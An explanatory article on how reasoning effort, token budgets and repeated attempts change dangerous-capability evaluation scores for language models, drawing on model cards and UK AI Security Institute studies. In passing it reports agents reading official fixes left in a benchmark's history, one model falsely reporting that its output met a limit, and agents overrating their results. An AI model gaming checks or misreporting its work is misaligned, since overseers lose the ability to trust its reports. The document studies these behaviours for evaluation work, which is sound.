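# How reasoning effort affects dangerous-capability evaluations of language models

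## What reasoning effort is and what dangerous-capability tests measure

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a language model reasons before it answers or between the steps of a longer task. Developers of the leading models offer it to programmers as a named level, such as low, high or xhigh, and to ordinary users as a slider or a button. It matters for safety because the same model can score very differently at different levels on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm. How often the model refuses harmful requests may also vary with the level. A result at one level therefore may not hold at another, and evaluators may not test the level that most people use.

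### Text before the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. An ordinary chat model starts its answer with the first token. A reasoning model first writes intermediate text, in which it can break a problem into parts, try an approach, find an error and start again. It then writes an answer that draws on that text. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the intermediate text can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which the customer pays for but does not see. Recent models also reason between actions, for instance after reading a program's output and before issuing the next command.

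All of this is inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. To make the amount adjustable, developers have to train the model to respond to a signal. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download. Their signal is a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The line selects one of three levels, and the average length of the reasoning rises with the level. *K2-V2* (2025) describes another open model, which was taught three levels by supervised fine-tuning, or training on worked examples, with a different marker at the start of the reasoning for each level.

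The fullest account of the mechanism comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The system prompt carries an effort number *b* between 1 and 100. During reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well, DeepSeek subtracted a penalty for long reasoning from each attempt's reward:

penalty = min{C, k(b) × ℓ/L}, with k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b₀)/τ)

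Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens in the attempt, L a reference length, C a cap on the deduction, k₀ the basic strength of the penalty and b₀ the lowest effort level in training. The constant τ sets how fast the penalty shrinks as effort rises. When *b* rises by τ, the penalty per reasoning token falls to about 37 per cent of what it was. Training compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same problem and the same effort number. At low effort, a long chain of reasoning is worthwhile only if it improves the result enough to offset the penalty, but at high effort the penalty is almost zero, so the model learns to write more when the number is higher.

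A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same at every effort level. DeepSeek sells one set of weights at three levels, low, high and max, which stand for effort 50, 75 and 100. Raising effort from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 82.4 to 90.6 per cent, while the model produced roughly two and a half times as much output. Most of the gain came at the lower end of that range. Scores rose less steadily in *Argo-Bench* (2026), an outside test of agents that work with company data, where the same model scored 21.6 at low, 20.5 at high and 25.4 at max.

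### How people set the amount

The forecasting company FutureSearch has pointed out that there are two kinds of control, a cap on the number of reasoning tokens, often called a "thinking budget", and an effort level. Effort levels are now the dominant kind. OpenAI's are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though few models offer all seven. Anthropic has five, from low to max, and its *Effort* guide calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Even at low effort, Claude models still reason on hard enough problems, but less than they would at a higher level. Lower effort also makes tool calls fewer and terser.

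The default reasoning effort varies by model. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium, as does OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A program that doesn't set a level therefore drops from high to medium when it switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

Chat products offer similar settings under friendlier names. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider for Plus and Pro subscribers, with positions that Android Authority listed as Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Free users got a smaller default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a "Think" button for harder questions. Anthropic says users of the Claude apps pick a level from a menu that marks one as the default. Its *Steering thinking* guide also tells developers that adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message encourages reasoning on that turn.

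The same effort label can mean different amounts of reasoning on different models. In *Argo-Bench*, Kimi K3 ran at high effort when set to medium, and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran at high when set to extra-high. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of reasoning as on Claude Sonnet 5. Two results reported "at high effort" may therefore reflect quite different amounts of computation, and readers can tell only if token counts are reported with the scores.

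### Effort, budget, attempts and separate models

Discussions of "more thinking" run together four things that an evaluator can vary independently.

Reasoning effort applies to each call to the model, while the token budget limits the total text, including reasoning, that the model may read and write during the whole task. A task may take hundreds of calls. High effort does not guarantee a large budget. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers set a hard cap on the length of a response, and a response that hits OpenAI's cap can end before the model has written any visible text. An evaluator who chooses maximum effort and a tight cap may therefore record failures caused by the cap.

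Effort influences how much of the budget a task uses, in ways that are easy to misjudge. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at their various effort levels on the same tasks, and looked closely at the tasks that a model solved at every level. On those tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh, and re-read a growing history at each call. Its cost rose about four and a half times with no gain in success. Turning reasoning off did not reliably reduce cost either. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning. An agent with its reasoning switched off can still use a lot of inference compute by repeatedly acting and looking at the result.

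An evaluator can also run a model several times in parallel on one problem, say ten, and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Extra attempts can never lower the score, but more reasoning effort can. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to xhigh on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and lost eight that it had solved before. They ran each task once per level, so chance explains some of the losses, and perhaps most of them. Still, a model that can solve a task at low effort may fail it in the scored run at high effort.

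A fast product may also be a different model. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes GPT-5 as a system made up of a fast model, a deeper reasoning model, and a router that sends each query to one or the other. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) notes that the fast model, GPT-5 Chat, was a non-reasoning model. If every effort level uses the same weights, as at DeepSeek, a test at maximum effort shows what any customer could reach by changing the effort setting. But if the fast product has its own weights, that test does not directly measure its capabilities, and the evaluator has to test it separately.

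### GPT-5.1 Instant and the blurred line

A fast mode is a model or setting that answers with little or no reasoning first, and a deliberative mode is one that reasons at length before it answers or acts. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI released in November 2025, fits neither description well. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), described it as ChatGPT's most used model and the first Instant model with adaptive reasoning, which means that the model determines for each query whether to reason before it responds. OpenAI credited this with significant improvements in competition mathematics and programming.

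GPT-5.1 Auto used both a router and adaptive reasoning, which are easy to confuse. The router sent each query to either GPT-5.1 Instant or GPT-5.1 Thinking, and the chosen model then adjusted how much it reasoned. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was confused about whether one mechanism had replaced the other in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's own document. GPT-5.1 Thinking varied its reasoning time more than its predecessor did, taking about half as long on the quickest tasks and twice as long on the slowest.

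OpenAI offered ChatGPT's Thinking model to programmers as plain GPT-5.1, and Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* page lists its default effort as none. A programmer who called the "Thinking" model without changing that setting therefore got no reasoning, even though a person who chose "Instant" in ChatGPT could get some.

The risk depends on which queries trigger reasoning. OpenAI said that "more challenging questions" do. Requests for help with a difficult step in virology or in an attack on a computer network are challenging, so a nominally fast model probably reasons before answering many of the queries that worry evaluators most. The average response time or number of reasoning tokens over ordinary traffic would not reveal this.

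Newer models have moved further in this direction. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject any request that sets effort to none, and adaptive reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5 cannot be turned off. "Fast" and "deliberative" are best understood as two ends of a range, and a claim about a fast mode should include a record of how much the model actually reasoned.

### What the tests contain

The gpt-oss model card covers most of the range of tests in use. OpenAI tested biology and chemistry mainly with long-form questions about biological risk, questions about laboratory protocols, and problems that ask the model to find out why an experiment went wrong. The evaluator marks the answers against a key or a rubric. Because a question usually takes one call to the model, nearly all the compute goes into the reasoning before the answer, and the effort setting directly affects the score.

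Capture-the-flag tasks come from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a short string, the flag, in a program or server with a deliberate weakness, and the model must break in and return the string. Success is easy to check, but each task tests only one skill. A cyber range is closer to a real intrusion because it simulates a network, and the model has to chain many steps, from finding a way in to reaching a particular machine or file. For AI research, which OpenAI categorizes as "AI self-improvement", the card lists tests in which the model fixes real open-source software, makes code changes like those OpenAI's own engineers make, or tries to replicate published AI research (PaperBench).

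A model needs a scaffold for the last three kinds of task, because it cannot do them just by writing an answer. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) calls this layer a harness and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. A poor result in these tests may come from the reasoning effort, the token budget or the quality of the scaffold.

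The effect of reasoning effort on a score depends on what the test requires. On harmless benchmarks in the same card, the larger gpt-oss model improved from 50.4 per cent at low effort to 92.5 at high effort on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, without tools. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it improved from 85.9 to 90.0, though MMLU also left less room for improvement. Reasoning helps much more when an answer takes many dependent steps than when it depends on recalling a fact. Dangerous-capability tests require both, which is one reason to expect effort to affect biology and hacking scores differently.

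Scores can also rise with effort because the model looks up the answer more often. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro leaves the official fix in the project's history, where an agent can find it. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and on 75.0 per cent at xhigh. After they removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent. DeepSeek reported a similar problem in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, where its model decompiled parts of the operating system to look for vulnerabilities. It is hard to say whether that is cheating or part of the skill a hacking test is meant to measure.

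### From a score to a safety tier

Evaluators can compare a model's score with an expert baseline, which is how human specialists score on the same questions or tasks. They can also compare it with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards against misuse, such as refusal training, automated monitors, account enforcement and access checks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in a category enters the High safety tier for that category, which determines the safeguards it needs. Test scores are treated as indications of whether a model has reached a threshold, and the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews them.

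The default gpt-oss model stayed below High in all three categories. Because anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it, OpenAI also fine-tuned the larger model for biological and for cyber harm, as an attacker might, and tested the result. This is a form of elicitation, in which evaluators use prompts, tools and compute to bring out the most a model can do. The advisory group judged that the retrained model also fell short of High. OpenAI then compared it with existing open models, and on most of the tests at least one of them came close to its score without any special training.

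Reasoning effort is part of elicitation, just as prompts and tools are. Anthropic's documentation advises customers to reserve the max level for "measuring the model's ceiling" and for rare tasks where time and tokens do not matter. DeepSeek's table of cyber results also gives its model's scores at max. Testing at max is a sensible way to find an upper limit, but it doesn't show how the model performs at the default level.

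### Ceiling, everyday performance and willingness

The subject involves three questions: what is the most a model can do, what can it do at the effort setting people use, and what does it refuse to do? The first two concern capability, and the third concerns refusal, which can also change with effort. Capability and refusal can each be measured at low and high effort, which gives four separate quantities.

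| | Low effort (fast mode) | High effort (deliberative mode) |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Everyday performance: the score on dangerous tasks at the default or lowest level, with refusals out of the way and good tools in place | The ceiling: the score on the same tasks at the highest level, with a large token budget and full elicitation |
| **Refusal** | The share of harmful requests that the model declines when it answers at once, including requests that use tricks to get past refusal training | The share of the same requests that it declines after it has reasoned at length |

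Each cell needs its own measurement. Capability tests require a model that does not refuse, because a refusal would otherwise look like inability. An ordinary chat product may refuse, so a low score from one is weak evidence of low capability. The low-effort test in the top left cell needs a serious scaffold, just as the test in the top right cell does, because a person who uses the fast mode can still give it tools or ask the same question fifty times.

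An evaluator also can't calculate a model's everyday score from its highest score, or the reverse, because the gap between them differs from model to model. In *Argo-Bench*, GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 5.7 at low effort to 15.0 at extra-high, while Gemini 3.8 Flash improved between low and medium effort and then stopped improving.

Refusal is no more predictable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports results on a test of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. GPT-5 Thinking avoided disallowed output in 97.4 per cent of cases, and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant did so in 68.3 per cent. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 96.7 per cent for Thinking and 97.6 per cent for Instant. These are separate products with separate training, so the figures do not isolate the effect of reasoning. They do show that a fast mode's score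 can rise by nearly thirty points in three months while the deliberative mode's score barely changes, so one mode's score is not a reliable guide to the other's.

In the same document, OpenAI treated GPT-5.1 as High in biology and chemistry, and judged that it had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It applied these ratings to both Instant and Thinking. A practical argument for using a single tier is that a user can move from the table's left column to its right column by adjusting a slider or adding a sentence to the prompt, and a model with adaptive reasoning can do so without any action by the user.

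## Why a capability score depends on the compute spent

Higher reasoning effort, a larger token budget and extra attempts all give a model more inference compute, but they raise its score in different ways.

### How extra tokens become correct answers

Within a single call, longer reasoning gives the model room for more dependent steps. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how much room a problem needs. They gave five open DeepSeek models problems of adjustable size, such as adding up a list of *n* numbers, with *n* between 2 and 500. The length of the correct answers roughly followed a power law:

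length = A × n^α

Here A and α are constants that the team estimated for each task and model. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the largest problems first, including some that the model could have solved with more tokens. The bigger models solved larger problems than the smaller ones, but showed little sign of needing fewer tokens for a problem of a given size. The study used small models and toy problems, so the exact law may not hold for leading models, but larger problems probably still take them more tokens.

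In agentic tasks, the model also uses tokens to act. It runs a command, reads the error message, changes its approach and tries again. Each round adds to the history, which in a long run outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Scaffolds handle this through compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary. Without compaction or something like it, an agent may not be able to use a large token budget.

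### Separate attempts and pass@k

Starting again from scratch raises pass@k in a predictable way. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 5 per cent and k = 12, it is 0.95^12, or about 54 per cent, so pass@12 is about 46 per cent. A model that nearly always fails a task in a single run therefore has an almost even chance of succeeding at least once in 12 runs, and a 90 per cent chance in 45 runs.

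The formula applies to one task at a time and can mislead when applied to an average over many tasks. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 simulated workdays, three times each. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest effort, passed 68.2 per cent of single runs. If every workday had been equally hard, it would have passed about 97 per cent of them at least once and 32 per cent all three times. The actual figures were 84.0 and 50.0 per cent, because the agent passed some workdays almost every time and others almost never, and more attempts do not help on a task the model has no chance of solving.

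Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, and credited a model if any of five answers was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this raised GPT-4o's score from 48.1 to 74.2 per cent, close to the 77.7 per cent that the best reasoning model averaged in single runs. But each GPQA question has four options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76 per cent of the time. 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model has to construct a solution, is a fairer comparison. GPT-4o rose from 13.0 to 35.1 per cent on it, while the best reasoning model averaged 96.1, which shows that separate short attempts were a poor substitute for long reasoning on a problem with many linked constraints.

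### Compute curves

A compute curve shows how a score grows with the tokens spent. The best worked example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define it for each attempt *i* as

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

where s_i is the best score the attempt ever reached and κ_i is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. The compute curve is the average of S_i(t) over all attempts. On a pass-or-fail test, its height at one million tokens is the share of attempts that had succeeded by then.

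Because the curve is cumulative, it can never fall. A model that finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one still gets credit, so the curve doesn't show any accuracy lost by using extra tokens.

If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, a larger budget would probably have produced more successes. The score at the cap is then only a lower bound on the model's capability. McFadyen and colleagues judge this by the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

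g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where y is the height of the curve. They count a curve as still rising if *g* is at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which works out at a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling. A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks. It may reflect a limit on turns, a timeout or a poor scaffold, so it establishes a limit only for that test set-up.

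Published reports rarely show how a score changes with compute, or even state how much compute was used. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their study, and 42 gave no token budget.

### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The main experiment covered three generations of models from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. The companies released them between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model ran with the same scaffold on five benchmarks:

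- TerminalBench, the command-line tasks that Sun and colleagues also used, in an earlier version
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for repairs to real software
- FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check
- HealthBench, in its hard version, which grades medical conversations against doctors' rubrics
- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields

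The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, since a model with many tries could guess its way through them.

The study also used data the institute had already collected on two cyber benchmarks: a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and a cyber range called The Last Ones. That brought the total to seven benchmarks and twelve models. Token budgets ranged from 5 million per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on the cyber range.

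In the main experiment, a model could submit an answer, keep working and submit again, up to 999 times. A separate model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. In the no-feedback condition, the model got the same message, "Your answer has been saved", after every submission. In the correctness-feedback condition, it was told whether each answer was right, and the run stopped at the first fully correct one. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition.

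To see what the larger budgets added, the researchers estimated the budget that other evaluators typically allow and measured the improvement beyond it.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
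| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot. McFadyen and colleagues report them as 11.9 ± 10.4 and 11.7 ± 11.0 points. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath amounts to between one and two extra problems per model, because the test had only twelve problems. Evaluators already run SWE-Bench Pro with very large budgets, so doubling them again added little. On HealthBench, the budget grew about six-hundredfold but the score hardly changed. The models may lack the medical knowledge they need, although the researchers also suspect their scaffold and the automated grader. On both cyber benchmarks, most models were still improving when they reached the budget cap.

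The researchers think that extra compute helps when a task lets the model search, test and revise. Most of the results fit this explanation, which suggests that extra compute will affect some dangerous-capability tests more than others. An agent working in a network can see the result of each action it tries, while a model answering a written question about a laboratory protocol gets no such feedback.

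### Reach, reliability and efficiency

Newer models generally did better at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues asked whether these models were solving new tasks (reach), solving the same tasks more often (reliability), or solving them with fewer tokens (efficiency). A task counts as within reach if at least two independent attempts solve it, so a single lucky run is not enough. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on tasks within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

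Reach improved on every benchmark in this analysis. In a regression, the estimated chance that a FrontierMath problem of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 63 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, but the rise on SWE-Bench Pro was less than four points. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest model needed about a third fewer tokens than the oldest on TerminalBench and a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

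Progress therefore came mostly from tasks that older models could not solve or solved only occasionally. An evaluator who keeps the same small compute budget every year may miss some of this progress, and is likely to miss the most in the newest models, which are the ones safety decisions concern.

### One long attempt or several short ones

Compute used in one long attempt is serial, and compute used in several separate attempts is parallel. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by fixing the total compute budget and splitting it into one, two, five or ten equal parts. At the full budget, ten short attempts scored higher than one long attempt on all five benchmarks. The difference was large on HealthBench (78.4 against 50.1 per cent) and Humanity's Last Exam (60.6 against 41.7 per cent), but only about three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

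At smaller total budgets, one long attempt can beat ten short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts overtook one at around 219,000 tokens in total. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did so only between 23 and 30 million, because the model needs enough tokens in each attempt to understand the code before it can fix anything. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. An evaluator who reports pass@10 but gives each attempt a tight budget may therefore understate what a recent model can do.

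More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it accepts a wrong answer with probability *q*, the chance of at least one false success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. The grader for Humanity's Last Exam made this mistake about once in 2,000 submissions, which adds at most half a percentage point over ten attempts. With an error rate of 1 per cent, however, a model that never gave a right answer would have a 63 per cent chance of appearing to succeed at least once in a hundred attempts. Tests that rely on an automated grader and a rubric have this problem, which capture-the-flag tests largely avoid.

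### Do feedback and resubmission inflate the curves?

A sceptic might object that these curves give credit for guessing. Real users aren't told when an answer is right, and few exams allow 999 attempts.

The runs without feedback address part of this objection. On FrontierMath, the gain beyond the typical budget was 11.4 points without feedback and 11.9 with it, so feedback explains almost none of the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 with it, so nearly half of the 15.5-point gain depended on telling the model when it was wrong.

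Resubmission made more difference, raising the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over both conditions, from about 24 per cent at the first submission to 42 per cent at the best. Without feedback, the improvement from first to best ranged from 5.3 points on FrontierMath to 12.7 on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. Few of the 999 permitted tries mattered, since 90 per cent of the improvement on FrontierMath and HealthBench came within the first three submissions.

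Even the no-feedback condition is generous, because it gives credit for any correct submission, whether or not the model would have settled on it. McFadyen and colleagues therefore rescored the same runs using only the first or only the last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had one. The pattern of gains from serial and parallel compute stayed the same under each scoring rule, so generous scoring raises some success rates but does not account for the effect of compute.

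How much correctness feedback matters in a dangerous-capability test depends on whether a real attacker would get it. Someone breaking into a server learns at once whether an exploit worked, so the feedback is realistic there. Someone with ten candidate protocols for growing a virus can't tell which is right without laboratory work, so the score for the model's first or last answer better reflects the help they would get.

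### What changes when effort itself changes

The institute's main experiment didn't compare fast and deliberative modes. Every run used high effort (xhigh for the Claude models and high for the GPT models) and allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call. Only the total budget and the use of attempts varied. The curves therefore don't show how a fast mode would perform with ten million tokens. It might stay behind at every budget, or it might catch up by acting and checking more often.

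Sun and colleagues varied the effort setting directly. The table gives their scores, in per cent, for the four models that offer both "none" (no reasoning) and "xhigh". Each cell lists the scores at none, low and xhigh. The SWE-Bench Pro column uses the version from which the team removed the official fixes.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
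| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3 / 96.7 / 99.7 | 82.4 / 91.0 / 93.1 | 66.3 / 76.4 / 82.0 | 43.2 / 59.1 / 59.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 / 89.7 / 97.0 | 72.6 / 86.1 / 89.8 | 60.7 / 65.2 / 74.2 | 52.3 / 50.0 / 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3 / 75.7 / 96.7 | 64.0 / 81.8 / 90.0 | 39.3 / 49.4 / 70.8 | 40.9 / 47.7 / 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7 / 72.3 / 97.3 | 81.8 / 78.8 / 90.0 | 75.3 / 57.3 / 75.3 | 50.0 / 56.8 / 50.0 |

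More effort raises the average score, most of all in mathematics. For the GPT models, much of the gain on single-answer questions comes from the first step, from no reasoning to a little. The gain was even more concentrated in that step in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a study of mazes in which GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes with no reasoning, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium. A test that compares only low with high effort would miss most of that difference, and so would a developer who treats "low" as equivalent to no reasoning.

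Claude Sonnet 5 is an exception. It scored higher with reasoning off (the "none" setting) than at low effort on three of the four benchmarks, and on Terminal-Bench it did as well with reasoning off as at xhigh. This may be because the model works through the problem in its visible text when it has no hidden reasoning. Evaluators therefore can't assume that "none" gives the lowest score.

On the two agentic benchmarks, the average gains are smaller and less regular. Five of the eight models scored higher on Terminal-Bench at their highest setting than at their lowest, one scored the same and two scored lower. SWE-Bench Pro had only 44 tasks, so a difference of a few points there means little. When the team ran another coding benchmark four times, models failed previously solved tasks about as often as expected by chance, so these failures do not establish that higher effort makes particular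 tasks harder.

DeepSeek saw the same contrast within one model. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, accuracy rose smoothly with effort on all eight reasoning benchmarks, on one of them from 25.3 to 65.6 per cent. On coding tasks with various scaffolds, the model always produced more output at higher effort, but accuracy levelled off or dipped at some intermediate settings. An earlier comparison, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), found no improvement from higher effort in 21 of 36 runs, using models that are now well out of date.

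### Where more effort does not help

The gap between multi-step problems and recall in the gpt-oss results also appears in other models. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on seven benchmarks, dividing the gain in accuracy by the increase in tokens. This ratio was high for mathematics and programming and low for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which they class as tests of recall. It also fell at the highest effort settings, where raising GPT-5.5 from high to xhigh added 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

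An experiment on faulty programs separates the effects of thinking and information more cleanly. In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models revise 194 faulty functions, with or without an extra planning step and with or without a specification of what the code should do. The planning step raised the share of hidden tests passed by 13 percentage points at the weak end of the capability range and by less than one point at the strong end. The specification raised it by 6 to 14 points for every model. The planning step was short, up to about 2,000 tokens, and the models ran without hidden reasoning, so the experiment doesn't directly test effort settings. But it suggests that strong models often get stuck because they lack information. If so, more effort should help more when the model can search for what it is missing, and an evaluator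 who withholds internet access may measure a smaller gain from effort than a real user would get.

Higher reasoning effort can also lead a model to explore its environment less. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that high effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. The loss was clearest on tasks where the agent had to notice a problem that nobody had assigned to it. Among those tasks, Kimi's pass rate fell from 52 to 27 per cent on the ones whose underlying work it could do alone. It wrote 26 per cent more text per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89, so it read less of the shared workspace that contained the problem. In *CoworkerBench*, higher effort cut failures to take a required action by 30 per cent, but cut failures to refrain from a forbidden one by only 10 per cent.

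Some models reason at length from a wrong starting point, so extra effort can lower their scores. *CaveBench* (2026) tests reasoning about physical apparatus from images. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 59.5 to 74.0 per cent but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5 to 8.0 per cent. The paper suggests that with extra effort a model attends to more details, which it may misread and then reason from. Length alone can also reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open 32-billion-parameter models on competition mathematics with budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens, then fell. Larger and newer models may peak much later, or not within any budget that evaluators use.

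More effort also does not reliably improve a model's judgement of its own work. Sun and colleagues found that agents checked their work more often at high effort, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed. In one Terminal-Bench run at its highest effort, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the official check, while the low-effort run passed. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that develop models on their own, a task closer to AI research. Higher effort improved only some measures of quality and did not appear to reduce the agents' tendency to overrate their results.

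A single run at maximum effort may therefore understate what a model can do. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest reasoning level and repeated it at the highest only if a correctness check failed. This matched or beat the highest level alone for every model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it raised Kimi K3's score from 73.0 to 84.3 per cent. Part of the gain must come from the second attempt, since the comparison gave the highest level only one. The result still matters to an evaluator looking for the most a model can do, because a determined user can also try twice and change the setting in between.

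## Results of cyber-attack and AI-research tests at rising budgets

Cyber tests give the clearest evidence of what a larger token budget adds to a dangerous capability. Most of that evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses a suite of narrow capture-the-flag tasks and two cyber ranges.

### Narrow cyber tasks

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to pay for long runs because most models lost track of what they had tried or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint experiment with the security company Irregular that tested whether this was still true. Each organisation tested models from before and during November 2025 on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used a form of compaction.

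Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose above 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. That would be about six tasks in a suite of 71, the size in McFadyen and colleagues' study. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If the pattern continued, matching the gain from the twentyfold increase between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens would take another twentyfold increase, to a billion tokens.

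Newer models gained more from the large budgets than older ones. AISI cautioned that it could not separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, and that it had too few runs to estimate true success rates precisely. But McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of models. They tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on the capture-the-flag suite, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even the scores at that budget are lower bounds.

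Newer models also need less compute for tasks they can solve. Output tokens per solution fell more across model generations on the capture-the-flag suite than on the coding benchmarks. A tight budget therefore limits a 2026 model less than it did a 2025 model on the same task, but it still keeps tests from showing that the newer model can finish harder tasks that the older one could not.

Individual runs cost little. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and under $60 for the most expensive. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,550 for one model. Irregular's costs ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

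Irregular suggests tracking cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. Cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Both organisations saw this pattern on their difficult tasks. The lowest point is a sensible estimate of what a success costs, but an evaluator who stopped at that budget would miss tasks that a model can solve only at a higher cost.

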